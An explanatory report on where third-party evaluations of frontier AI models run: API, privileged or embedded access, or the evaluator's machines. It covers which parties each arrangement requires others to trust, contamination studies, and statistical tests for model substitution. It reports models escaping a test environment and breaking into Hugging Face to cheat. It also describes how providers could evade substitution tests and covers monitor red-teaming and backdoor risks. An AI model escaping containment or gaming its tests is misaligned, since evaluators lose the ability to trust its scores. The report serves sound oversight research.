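# Where third-party evaluations of AI models run, and whom each arrangement requires the parties to trust

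## What does an outside evaluation involve, and what can each party do wrong?

An outside evaluation is a test of an AI company's model by an organization that isn't part of the company. Government institutes, non-profits and private firms run these tests to learn, for instance, whether a new model could help someone mount a cyberattack or make a biological weapon, and whether people can get around its safeguards. AI companies use the findings when deciding on a release and defending that decision in public. Most of these evaluations are voluntary. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes that developers decide who gets access to their models and in what form.

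A test can't start until the model and the questions are on the same computer. The company wants to keep its model from being copied, and the tester wants the same for its questions, but whoever controls that computer can usually copy both. Deployment topology refers to whose machines hold the model, the test and the tools, and it largely determines whom the parties have to trust.

### The assets and the parties

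The most valuable asset is the weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, because anyone who copies them has the model. Inference code loads the weights and produces an answer piece by piece. It runs with standing instructions to the model, sampling settings and often filters that block dangerous prompts or answers. Changing these can give the same weights quite different scores, so an agreement about which model to test has to cover them too.

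Evaluators often want a second, "helpful-only" version of the model, without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests the most capable models, lists such access among the conditions for a high-quality evaluation. To grant it, the company has to expose a more dangerous model than the one it sells.

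The tester's assets include more than a list of questions. UK AISI has a second language model mark open-ended answers against rubrics written by domain experts, and calibrates this "autograder" against human marks. The rubrics contain the right answers, so they need at least as much protection as the questions. Tests of agents, which are models that carry out multi-step tasks with software tools, also need a scaffold, a program that supplies the tools and prompts and helps the model recover from errors. Many also need a target computer with a hidden string that the model has to find. The run then produces logs and results. It is hard to decide where to keep the logs, because a full transcript contains both the tester's questions and the model's answers, and in biology or cybersecurity either may be hazardous.

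An outside evaluation can involve four parties. The provider is the company that owns the model, and the evaluator is the outside body that tests it. The host operates the computers on which the evaluation runs, and the hardware vendor makes their processors.

One organisation often fills several of these roles. Evaluators commonly reach a model through the provider's API (application programming interface), the online connection that customers' software also uses. The provider is then also the host, unless it rents servers from a cloud company. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, so the evaluator can host it. Two organisations can also share the evaluator's role, with one owning a secret question set and the other running it. The hardware vendor is always involved, but its honesty is a separate concern only when the other parties rely on its chips to keep secrets from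 the host.

### Four properties

Keeping the weights secret means that nobody obtains a copy without the provider's consent. Mistral, a French AI company, lost control of a model in early 2024. According to VentureBeat, its chief executive said that an employee of an early-access customer had leaked a compressed, watermarked version. Unauthorised use of a model without copying it is a lesser harm, because the provider can cut off an intruder's access but cannot recall a copied file. In April 2026, Anthropic was investigating a report that outsiders had reached its restricted model Claude Mythos Preview through a third-party vendor's environment (Fortune, 2026).

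Keeping a test secret means that the questions, rubrics and method stay with the evaluator. A leak does damage mainly through contamination, in which test material reaches a model's training data and the model's score then overstates its ability. *TRUCE* (Rajore, Chandran and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey which found that 42 per cent of the papers it reviewed may have leaked test data to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, totalling 4.7 million samples from 263 benchmarks. The researchers in those papers had queried the models through channels that did not rule out training on users' inputs. Contamination does not require bad intent, since a provider may struggle to recognise benchmark questions among its users' data and filter them out. A model can also break the secrecy on its own. ITPro's *An 'unprecedented cyber incident'* reports that in an internal OpenAI test, models escaped their test environment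 and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face to find information that would help them cheat.

Correct execution means running the agreed model, unaltered, on the agreed test with the agreed settings and grading. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) describes how a provider could violate this by swapping model versions, so that the evaluator tests one and the public gets another. The paper cites the precedent of Volkswagen, which installed software that used the steering wheel's position, the speed, the engine's running time and the air pressure to infer whether a car was undergoing an emissions test, and weakened the emission controls when it was not. An AI provider would not need to detect tests this way, because it usually knows which tests are running and keeps control of the system throughout.

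Honest reporting means the published result is the one the run produced, with nothing material left out. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) mentions developers who report only results obtained with safeguards on, which makes a system look less dangerous than it may be once someone defeats them. Outsiders can seldom tell when this happens. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) notes that the contracts behind privileged access are rarely public and that developers can substantially influence an assessment's timing, scope and publication.

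The investigation that followed the Hugging Face break-in shows how far that influence can go. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that three researchers carried out the only external investigation, in six days at OpenAI's offices. They worked through seven questions agreed beforehand and could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report. This is not evidence that OpenAI hid anything, but a reader of the report cannot rule it out.

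### The smallest colluding set

This report compares arrangements by the smallest colluding set for each property, which is the smallest group of parties that could break the property by misbehaving together. If the set has one member, everyone else has to trust that party, but if it has two, neither can break the property alone. The set doesn't count owners who reveal their own secrets, since a provider can always give away its weights and an evaluator its questions. This method is the report's own. The closest one in the literature is from Rajore and colleagues, who sort evaluations by which party the others trust.

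In a simple case, an evaluator writes 1,000 secret biology questions and sends them one by one to a model over an ordinary API. The provider runs the model on its own servers and returns the model's answers. The evaluator marks them on its own machines and publishes a score.

| Property | What a breach would take | Smallest colluding set |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy of the weights | The evaluator receives only text, and 1,000 answers do not amount to a copy of the model. Someone at the provider would have to hand the weights over. | None without the provider |
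| Secrecy of the test | The provider's servers receive every question in readable form, and the provider keeps them. | The provider alone |
| Correct execution | The provider routes the questions to another model, or the evaluator changes the questions or marks them wrongly. | The provider alone, or the evaluator alone |
| Honest reporting | The evaluator publishes a score that it did not obtain. | The evaluator alone; also the provider alone, if the contract lets it edit or block the report |

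The ordinary API thus protects the provider well but does not protect anyone else. If the provider rents its servers, however, the cloud company may be able to copy the weights on its own. If the evaluator uses another company's model as the autograder and reaches it over that company's API, that company also receives the questions and rubrics and could leak them on its own. A provider's promise not to keep the questions does not change the table, because the evaluator cannot check it. Bucknall and colleagues doubt that anyone could verify the "zero data retention" terms that some developers offer, and find it unclear whether those terms apply to outside evaluations.

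The count does not measure how likely misconduct is, and one party with a reputation to lose may be safer than two that both benefit from a good score. It also leaves out outsiders who break in and models that search for the answers themselves.

### What each side hides and what each needs to learn

As the table shows, the provider and the evaluator each hold something the other could misuse. Bucknall and colleagues call the difficulty of protecting both at once the mutual privacy problem, and define it using sets. The model's owner, M, and the evaluator, E, each have a private set, P_M or P_E, which is the part of their own knowledge that they want to keep from the other. Each also has a required set, R_M or R_E, which is the part of the other's knowledge that they may ask for in order to carry out or permit the evaluation. A privacy problem exists when one side needs something the other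 hides, that is, when P_M ∩ R_E or P_E ∩ R_M is not empty. The problem is mutual when neither intersection is empty.

The provider may keep private the model's weights, architecture, training methods and data, exact version, sampling procedure and the details of its safeguards. An evaluator would like to have much of this information. Knowing the version helps the evaluator check whether customers get the model that was tested. Knowing the training data helps the evaluator tell reasoning from recall. For example, GPT-4's ability to draw a unicorn in code looks less impressive if you know that collections of such animal drawings were already online.

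The conflict in the other direction is less obvious, because a provider doesn't directly need the test questions. It needs assurance that the evaluator is staying within agreed bounds and handling sensitive material securely. In the biology example, a provider might fairly want to know that the 1,000 prompts are a test and not an attempt to extract a recipe. The easiest way to find out is to read them, but then they are no longer secret. P_E and R_M overlap here only because providers usually get assurance by observing, so this half of the problem would go away if a provider could get the same assurance without seeing the questions.

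Some evaluators withhold material from developers. The makers of ARC-AGI, a puzzle benchmark, tested OpenAI's o3 on a "semi-private" set and did not send their fully private set through the company's API. UK AISI asks for guarantees that its testing won't be logged. It wants to share enough for developers to trust and act on its results without revealing its full method. But evaluators have little leverage as long as providers can refuse terms they dislike.

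Not everyone thinks the evaluator's secrecy is good. After an early audit by the group now called METR, Anthropic staff wrote that they could have helped the auditors find more if they had known more about the method. Secrecy also makes it harder for the public to judge whether a test was any good. Bucknall and colleagues answer that deeper access would give evaluators much of the benefit of collaboration, though they would have to rediscover some of what the provider already knows, and that an accreditation body could vouch for the evaluators' quality. However, deeper access exposes more of the provider's model, and an accreditation body is one more party to trust. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes the problem as "broadly unexplored", despite proposals for secure technical environments, encrypted tests and contracts.

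### Depth of access

How much of a model an evaluator can see is separate from where the model runs. Black-box access means seeing only the model's inputs and outputs. White-box access means also being able to see or change the model's weights, its activations (the intermediate values computed while processing a prompt) and its gradients (which show how a small change inside the model would alter its output). Grey-box access is anything in between, such as seeing the probabilities the model gives to each possible next word.

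Authors define these terms differently. Charnock and colleagues, who use them to define three access levels for the EU's Code of Practice, classify access to the model's written reasoning as black-box, whereas Brundage and colleagues classify it as grey-box. A published evaluation should therefore list what the evaluators could do with the model.

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that a model has too many possible inputs for queries alone to cover, and that black-box tests, which rely on such queries, have missed jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safeguards) and backdoors (hidden behaviour that a trigger sets off). *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, partly because it carries fewer risks than deeper access. These positions are compatible,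 because the minimum for an informative audit may not be enough for a rigorous one.

The more useful question is which tests need depth, and Goyal and colleagues measured this by training small "probe" networks as stand-ins for auditors and varying what each could see, how many queries it had and how large it was. Their results differ by task:

- For estimating how differently a classifier treats two groups, more queries and larger probes helped more than deeper access.
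- For detecting lies by four open-weight language models, only the first hidden layer that the auditor could see was crucial.
- For detecting whether a developer had passed off the model's response to one input as its response to another, access was decisive.

The third task directly tests whether the model was executed correctly, so its result supports giving evaluators deeper access to models. However, the result comes from 1,500 small classifiers, not large commercial models. An evaluator working over an API would also receive the internal signals from the provider it suspects, and the provider could try to fake those too.

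White-box tests can run without the weights leaving the provider's servers. Casper and colleagues use "de facto white-box" for an interface that lets an evaluator run any white-box procedure on a model that stays there. An evaluator may also hold a full copy of the weights and only ask the model questions. Wherever the model runs, deeper access can expose more of its secrets. Word probabilities can reveal a model's internal dimensions, and Casper and colleagues warn that certain combinations of weights and activations may let someone reconstruct the parameters, though a small subset of the weights reveals little by itself.

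### Three places to run the test

The evaluation can run on the provider's servers. The evaluator either connects over an API or works inside the company, on its systems, as an embedded evaluator. In both cases, the provider keeps the weights, and the evaluator sends it the test.

An outside evaluation can run on the evaluator's machines, using model weights that the provider has handed over or already published. The questions stay with the evaluator.

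Both sides can instead send their encrypted secrets to a secure enclave, a part of a computer that the computer's operator cannot read because the hardware isolates it and encrypts its memory. The computer may belong to the provider, the evaluator or a third company. The chip uses a built-in key to sign a statement of which software the enclave is running, and each side checks this statement before releasing its decryption key. Both sides therefore rely on the hardware vendor to make the chip and its signing key secure.

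## What is trusted when the model stays on the provider's servers?

Most outside evaluations of leading commercial models run on the provider's own servers. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that evaluators have typically used an API to test "checkpoints", which are versions of a model saved during training. Anyone with an account can use the public API, but some evaluators get privileged remote access to things customers don't get, such as unreleased models. Since March 2026, a few have also worked inside the companies. The provider hosts the model in every case, so the main question is how far the extra access lets an evaluator check what the provider is doing.

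### The public API

In the biology example, the provider received every question in readable form. Encrypting the connection doesn't prevent this, because the server has to decrypt a prompt before the model can process it. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026), which reports a trial that ran a Google Gemini model in an enclave, concludes that evaluators who want to keep a benchmark secret can't simply use the owner's API.

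The provider can also substitute another model, because the name in a request does not guarantee which model answers. The provider's logs record which model ran, but the evaluator's own record shows only the responses.

One advantage of public access over closer cooperation is that an evaluator can open an ordinary account and hide its test among customers' traffic. The provider still receives every question, but it can treat the test differently only if it recognises it. This works poorly for tests of dangerous abilities, because the filters on a public model may block the prompts.

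### How much a leaked test inflates a score

The 2024 estimate of 4.7 million leaked benchmark samples covered models that are now old, and it counted samples that may have reached OpenAI, whether or not OpenAI trained on them. A separate 2024 study, cited by Trask and colleagues, found strong signs that roughly half of 31 models had been trained on benchmark data.

*The Leaderboard Illusion*, a 2025 paper by Singh and colleagues, examined Chatbot Arena, a website where users put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The site passes the questions to the providers, so companies whose models appear more often collect more questions. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the site's data. To test how much this data helps, they trained a model on mixtures with different amounts of it. The model's win rate on a related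 benchmark rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent as the amount increased.

The same paper found that a company can raise its ranking without any leak. Trask and colleagues recount that one leading developer tested 27 private variants on the site and published the best scorer. If all 27 had been equally good and their scores had differed only by chance, the best score would still have averaged about two standard deviations above the true level.

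In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) measured how a leaked test set affects scores under controlled conditions. They trained small language models of 34 million to 344 million parameters on web text mixed with copies of the test set of MATH, a benchmark of 5,000 competition problems. They trained a separate model for each combination of size and number of copies, from zero to 3,162. Models trained with 10 copies or fewer scored close to the uncontaminated ones, but at around 100 copies, scores jumped to near the maximum.

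The models had memorised the solutions. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers in them, scores fell to the level of models that had never seen the test. The researchers also raised the sampling temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its next word, from 0 to 1. This roughly halved the scores of lightly contaminated models and cut those of heavily contaminated ones by a factor of up to 40.

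It is hard to say what this implies for a large commercial model. The largest model in the experiment was trained on about 7 billion tokens (word fragments), of which 100 copies of the test made up about 2 per cent. A commercial model is trained on far more text, so a leaked test would make up a much smaller share, and Schaeffer and colleagues found that extra fresh data weakens the effect of contamination. But larger models gained more from the same number of copies.

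A benchmark leak can inflate scores more in fine-tuning, the shorter training that follows pretraining, because there is less other data to dilute it. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) compares a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 15,000 clean examples with a version trained on 10,000 clean examples plus three repetitions of six complete benchmarks. The contaminated version averaged 53.3 per cent on those benchmarks, against 42.5 per cent for the clean one. Its score was higher on one mathematics contest, at 40 per cent against 21.7, but did not change on another.

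Schaeffer and colleagues trained their models on questions together with solutions. An evaluator who tests a model through an API sends the provider only the questions and can keep the marking rubric. To get the same benefit, the provider would have to write the answers itself or have a model write them, which is harder when the test is designed to be beyond current models. The experiments are therefore better evidence of the damage from leaking a whole benchmark than of the damage from leaking only its questions.

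Evaluators can't count on detecting contamination afterwards. Rajore and colleagues review the available methods, such as asking a model to complete a test question from its opening words, and conclude that none is foolproof. The result with reworded problems suggests that an evaluator could also hold back an altered version of its test and look for a gap between the model's scores on the two versions. But the evaluator can use each altered version only once, because the provider sees it when the test is run.

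ARC Prize, the foundation behind the ARC-AGI puzzles, divides its evaluation tasks into sets with different levels of exposure. For ARC-AGI-2, the second edition, it published one set of 120 tasks. It uses a semi-private set of the same size to score commercial models over their APIs, and accepts that providers may see those tasks. A third set of 120 is fully private and used only for competition entries that the organisers can run offline. Closed models are never tested on this set, so it stays hidden from their providers. If a closed model's semi-private score looked suspicious, the foundation would have to write new tasks to check it, because running the private set over the same API would expose that set too.

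### Privileged remote access

Providers give selected evaluators access that the public doesn't get. OpenAI has supported outside tests of early checkpoints since the launch of GPT-4, according to its *Strengthening safety with external testing*. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), OpenAI reported that outside assessors of its o3 model had received early checkpoints as well as the final candidates for launch. Some evaluators also get models with weaker safeguards. When Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's public models in 2025, both relaxed some of the safeguards outside the model that would have interfered with the tests, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other’s AI Models*.

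Privileged access can also include a model's reasoning. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the participating companies provided their most capable internal models along with raw chains of thought, the unedited reasoning a model writes before it answers. This reasoning may let an evaluator tell whether a model failed a task because it couldn't do it or because it didn't try. The companies also supplied non-public information about how they used and monitored AI internally. Britain's AI Security Institute says in *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* that Anthropic and OpenAI gave it non-public tools and details of their safeguards.

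With all this, the evaluator learns more about the model but still does not control the computer it runs on. The provider still sees the prompts, now knows who is sending them and why, and chooses which checkpoint is tested. An early checkpoint may behave differently from the product that customers get weeks later, even if nobody intends to deceive. A report on a pre-release test therefore needs to identify the version tested, and readers have to rely on the provider to say how that version relates to the released one.

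The provider normally keeps the logs too. Under a no-logging or "zero data retention" agreement, it promises to delete the prompts after answering them, or never to store them. The prompts must still be readable in the server's memory while the model processes them, so the promise covers only what happens to them afterward. To check it, an evaluator would have to inspect every system that handles a request, including filters, error reports and backups. Trask and colleagues note that a provider can break such an agreement by accidentally including private test data in a later training run.

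No-logging terms are also hard to combine with weakened safeguards. A provider that gives evaluators a model that will answer dangerous questions has good reason to monitor how they use it. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading developers, asks assessors for sufficient security guarantees, particularly when their version of a model has fewer safety measures than the released one. It also recommends giving them only the minimum information necessary. If the provider keeps no logs, it loses a way to detect misuse, and investigators may have less to examine after an incident.

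### Testing which model answered

An evaluator can test statistically whether an API is serving the promised model. A language model usually picks its words at random, weighted by probability, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Two models will usually give those answers in different proportions. The evaluator collects answers from the API and from a reference copy it trusts, then checks whether chance alone could explain the difference.

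Suppose a prompt asking for a coin toss is sent 200 times each to the reference copy and the API. The reference copy answers "heads" 120 times and the API 90 times, so the shares are 0.60 and 0.45, a difference of 0.15. If both sets came from the same model, the best estimate of its true share would be 210 out of 400, or 0.525. The typical chance difference between two samples of 200 would then be √(0.525 × 0.475 × 2/200), or about 0.05. The observed difference is three times that, and a gap at least that wide would happen by chance about 3 times in 1,000. With only 20 answers on each side, chance would produce such a gap about a third of the time, so the same shares would prove very little.

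Gao, Liang and Guestrin applied this idea to whole passages of text in their 2024 paper *Model Equality Testing*. Their method needs a score k for how similar two answers are, such as the number of positions at which the characters match. With x for answers from the reference and y for answers from the API, it computes

MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 × average k(x, y).

The first two terms measure how similar answers from the same source are to each other, and the last measures how similar they are to answers from the other source. If the two sources are the same model, the result should be close to zero. To learn how far it differs from zero by chance, the evaluator shuffles the labels "reference" and "API" many times and recomputes the result each time. With an average of 10 answers per prompt, the test had a median 77.4 per cent chance of detecting the altered models the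 researchers tried. The researchers then checked 31 commercial services offering Meta's open-weight Llama models and found that 11 gave answers distributed differently from those of Meta's published weights.

A difference does not prove fraud, because the provider may have compressed the model to save money, added a watermark or changed the standing instructions. A dishonest provider could also pass the test by sending only some requests to a substitute. If it did so with one request in five in the coin example, the expected gap would shrink from 0.15 to 0.03, and the evaluator would need about 5,000 answers on each side instead of 200 for equally strong evidence. A provider that recognised the test prompts could serve the genuine model for those alone. Cai and colleagues examined both tactics in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) and found that tests relying on text alone struggle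 to detect subtle or adaptive substitution. The probabilities the model assigns to each word are better evidence, but many APIs don't reveal them.

The main obstacle to checking a closed model is that the evaluator has no reference copy. The evaluator can save answers from a pre-release test and compare them with answers from the public API after launch, ideally collected through an ordinary account. This could expose a provider that showed evaluators one model and sold another, but not one that served the same wrong model both times. Legitimate changes before launch would also show up as differences.

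### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded evaluation is meant to narrow this gap by letting outsiders see the systems around the model. Charnock and colleagues define it as access to internal systems, staff and documents comparable to what employees doing similar work have. They count METR's work at Anthropic in March 2026 as the first example at a leading AI developer. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the company's system for monitoring its own AI agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. The second example was the six-day investigation at OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in.

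On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators on a continuing basis. Sam Altman of OpenAI then promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". On 18 September, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) named Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, as a partner. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years. In the announcement, Anthropic acknowledged that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

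Anthropic is paying Accenture directly for its work, though it wants pooled or government funding in the long run, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Anthropic was also in talks with METR, which would use its own money. On the day of the Accenture announcement, more than 100 AI researchers published a letter calling for embedded evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". They wanted evaluators that are not owned by AI companies, do no other significant business with them and are not paid according to their findings. A fixed fee from the provider would meet the last condition, but the evaluator might still worry about getting the next contract.

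OpenAI followed with a pilot. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November 2026, it announced agreements with four organisations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms at length:

- Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, is sending six people for four months. They will assess whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against the company and whether its safeguards would notice.
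- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful behaviour. It can sample checkpoints, training transcripts and monitoring records.
- Goodfire will analyse the models' internal computations, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

The fourth, Transluce, will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

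Critics replied that this was much less than an employee gets. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can in many cases approve the members of the outside teams and choose which staff they meet, and that OpenAI itself described METR's scope as narrower than METR had proposed. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI answered that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the approved list and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilot but thinks it breaks Altman's promise. The published terms do fall short of that promise, though a first phase may not show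 where the arrangement will end up.

Working inside the company does little to keep an evaluator's tests secret, because the evaluator runs its prompts and code on the provider's machines, possibly while an employee watches. Charnock and colleagues suggest protecting the provider's trade secrets by supervising evaluators, limiting what they can take off-site, and making them wait before joining a competitor. But supervision also makes it easier for the provider to learn the evaluator's method.

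Embedding can help most with correct execution. An evaluator that can see checkpoints, source code and monitoring records can compare them with the answers it gets. A provider that wanted to substitute another model would have to keep all this evidence consistent, and more employees would probably have to know about the substitution. The provider could still make the substitution without outside help, because it controls the machines and the records.

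What evaluators can publish depends on their contract. A Reuters investigation from October 2026, carried by the Indian Express as *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, cites people familiar with the talks who said that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over publication as of 5 October. Anthropic disputed that this described all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before decide what to publish, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said that it redacts confidential information but does not seek approval of the full text. In principles published in September, OpenAI also asked for time to fix problems before assessors disclose them, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*.

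Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential material, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. OpenAI can therefore still keep some evidence from the public, but if it refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

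### Whom each form requires the parties to trust

The table extends the earlier count for an ordinary API to the other two forms.

| | Public API | Privileged remote access | Embedded evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can read the prompts | Provider | Provider | Provider, possibly with the evaluator's code and notes |
| Who controls the model version | Provider | Provider | Provider, but the evaluator may be able to inspect it |
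| Who keeps the server logs | Provider | Provider, unless it agrees to keep none | Provider, which may show some to the evaluator |
| Secrecy of the weights | None without the provider | None without the provider | None without the provider if access controls hold; otherwise the evaluator alone |
| Secrecy of the test | Provider alone | Provider alone | Provider alone |
| Correct execution | Provider alone, or evaluator alone | Provider alone, or evaluator alone | Provider alone, or evaluator alone |
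| Honest reporting | Evaluator alone | Evaluator alone; also provider alone if it can block or edit the report | Evaluator alone; also provider alone if it can block or edit the report |

Giving evaluators more access thus does not by itself stop the provider from reading the test or serving another model, but it raises the chance that someone notices. It also puts the weights at risk, since an evaluator with an employee's permissions might get close enough to copy them. Providers can avoid this by letting embedded evaluators run a checkpoint but not download it.

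### Why evaluations still run this way

The main argument for this arrangement is that it protects the weights, because the provider doesn't have to make another copy or rely on the defences of a small non-profit. For sensitive internal systems, Charnock and colleagues argue that on-site work also allows stronger physical controls than remote access.

Keeping the model on the provider's servers also lets evaluators test the system that people use. A deployed model comes with filters, standing instructions, software tools and monitoring, which someone would have to rebuild around a copy of the weights on another computer. Some questions make sense only on the provider's premises, such as whether its monitors would catch an agent misbehaving on its own network.

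Using an API also costs less than embedded work, which requires both sides to commit staff and negotiate terms. The evaluator pays for its queries, or gets them free, and doesn't need the specialised servers that a large model requires. With the public API, it doesn't need the provider's agreement either. An API may be good enough for a test whose questions are published or that the evaluator can afford to replace. It is less suitable for a secret test that took experts a year to write, because a single run gives the provider every question.

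## What is trusted when the evaluation runs on the evaluator's machines?

An evaluator that wants to keep its questions from the provider can move the evaluation onto machines it controls in two ways. With a full copy, the evaluator holds the weights and runs everything itself, so the questions never reach the provider, but the weights are put at risk. With split hosting, the evaluator runs only the scaffold, the tools and any practice network, while the model stays on the provider's servers and answers over an API. This avoids the risk to the weights, but the provider can still read whatever the evaluator sends to the model.

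### Open-weight models

Evaluators routinely use full copies of open-weight models, because the provider has already published the weights. The evaluator downloads the weights, loads them onto GPUs (the chips that run most AI models) and tests the model there. It doesn't need the provider's permission, and the provider may never learn about the test. AISI points out that providers can't change or withdraw open weights that are already in use, so an evaluator can repeat a test on the same model years later.

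The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, regularly tests Chinese models this way, and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan directs it to publish evaluations of the leading ones. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that American companies already widely use Chinese open-weight models, and warned that ordinary evaluations may miss differences in how these models behave.

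CAISI's first evaluation of this kind, in September 2025, covered three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the evaluation used 19 benchmarks, including private ones that CAISI built with universities and other federal agencies. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that CAISI ran the weights locally instead of calling an API, which kept the private tests away from DeepSeek. CAISI has also evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI.

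CAISI (2026) reports that it evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro by loading the weights onto cloud GPUs and using the settings that DeepSeek recommends. To rule out a configuration error, it reproduced DeepSeek's score on GPQA-Diamond, a public set of difficult science questions. An evaluator that hosts a model needs a check like this because a wrong setting can lower the score without anyone noticing. But one matching score is limited evidence, because short science questions would not reveal a fault that appears only in long agent tasks.

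CAISI's results differed sharply between public and non-public tests:

| Test | Who can see the tasks | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | Public | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | Public | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| PortBench (software) | CAISI's own, unpublished | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set (puzzles) | Some outside companies may have seen it | 79% | 63% | 46% |

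DeepSeek's model came within a point of Opus 4.6 on GPQA-Diamond but trailed it by 16 points on PortBench. Contamination of the public tests may explain the difference. But PortBench, which asks a model to rewrite command-line programs in another programming language, may also demand skills that DeepSeek's model lacks. The model also did poorly on a cybersecurity test that CAISI had assembled from a university's existing challenges, so secrecy alone can't explain the gap. CAISI committed to its list of benchmarks in advance, so it didn't pick the ones that made DeepSeek look worst.

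Comparing an open model with closed ones can also expose a private test. CAISI presumably reached GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.6 through their providers' servers. If so, it kept PortBench secret from DeepSeek but not from OpenAI or Anthropic.

The most recent government test in this series shows what evaluators lose when they don't have the weights. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. On 23 July, the British and American institutes released *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They had run only some of their cyber tests because of the model's "hosting setup", which they did not describe. They based their overall estimate of its cyber ability on one public benchmark of 41 tasks, so it was less certain than their estimates for other models. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, quotes AISI's plan to test Kimi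 K3 on the same basis as earlier open models once the weights were public. AISI had used 70 narrow cyber tests for those earlier models. Moonshot has since released the weights, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

A government evaluator may have interests of its own. When CAISI published its first DeepSeek results, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said they showed that "American AI dominates". Other researchers can download the same weights and repeat the public tests, which limits how far CAISI could misreport those results. They can't repeat the private tests, so they have to trust CAISI for those scores.

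### Why providers rarely hand over proprietary weights

Providers of closed models occasionally give outsiders direct access to the weights for tests that require it, such as those that read or alter a model's activations. Trask and colleagues say that this usually requires a close relationship with the company, and sometimes employment there. They also say that, to their knowledge, no outside evaluator has received a frontier model's weights "in the clear" (unencrypted) in order to protect a benchmark, though they did not base this on a survey. They may favor the enclave system that the paper presents as the alternative, since many of them work at Google or OpenMined, which helped build it, but they are also well placed to know what providers agree to.

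The providers' caution has a well-known precedent. In February 2023, Meta distributed its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the full weights ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent.

The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank, has mapped what could go wrong when providers give outside evaluators access. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) draws on individual consultations and three online workshops held between October and December 2025. These involved 39 experts in all, including evaluators, government officials and AI company staff. Google supported the project. The study covers only closed models and excludes evaluations by government regulators.

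It sorts the security risks into seven categories:

- **Model theft:** someone obtains a working copy, either by taking the weights or by training an imitation on the model's answers.
- **Capability reconstruction:** someone learns enough about the training methods and data to build a similar model.
- **Model manipulation:** someone alters the model, for instance by inserting a backdoor.
- **Jailbreak or safety bypass:** someone gets around the safeguards without changing the model.
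- **Accidental exposure:** sensitive material gets out through a mistake.
- **Credential compromise:** someone steals the login details that give an evaluator access.
- **Access persistence:** an evaluator's access stays open after the agreed period and someone exploits it.

The authors treat weaponisation, the use of a model to cause real harm, as a possible result of the others. Their Access–Risk Matrix rates each risk for different kinds of access. A high rating means that the access is a main route to the harm, which would be much harder to cause without it. A medium rating means that the access makes the harm meaningfully easier, and a low one that it contributes only indirectly. These are the three kinds of access that matter most here:

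| Risk | Sending queries | Reading the internals | Changing the internals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model theft | Medium | High | Medium |
| Capability reconstruction | Low | Medium | Not rated |
| Model manipulation | Not rated | Not rated | High |
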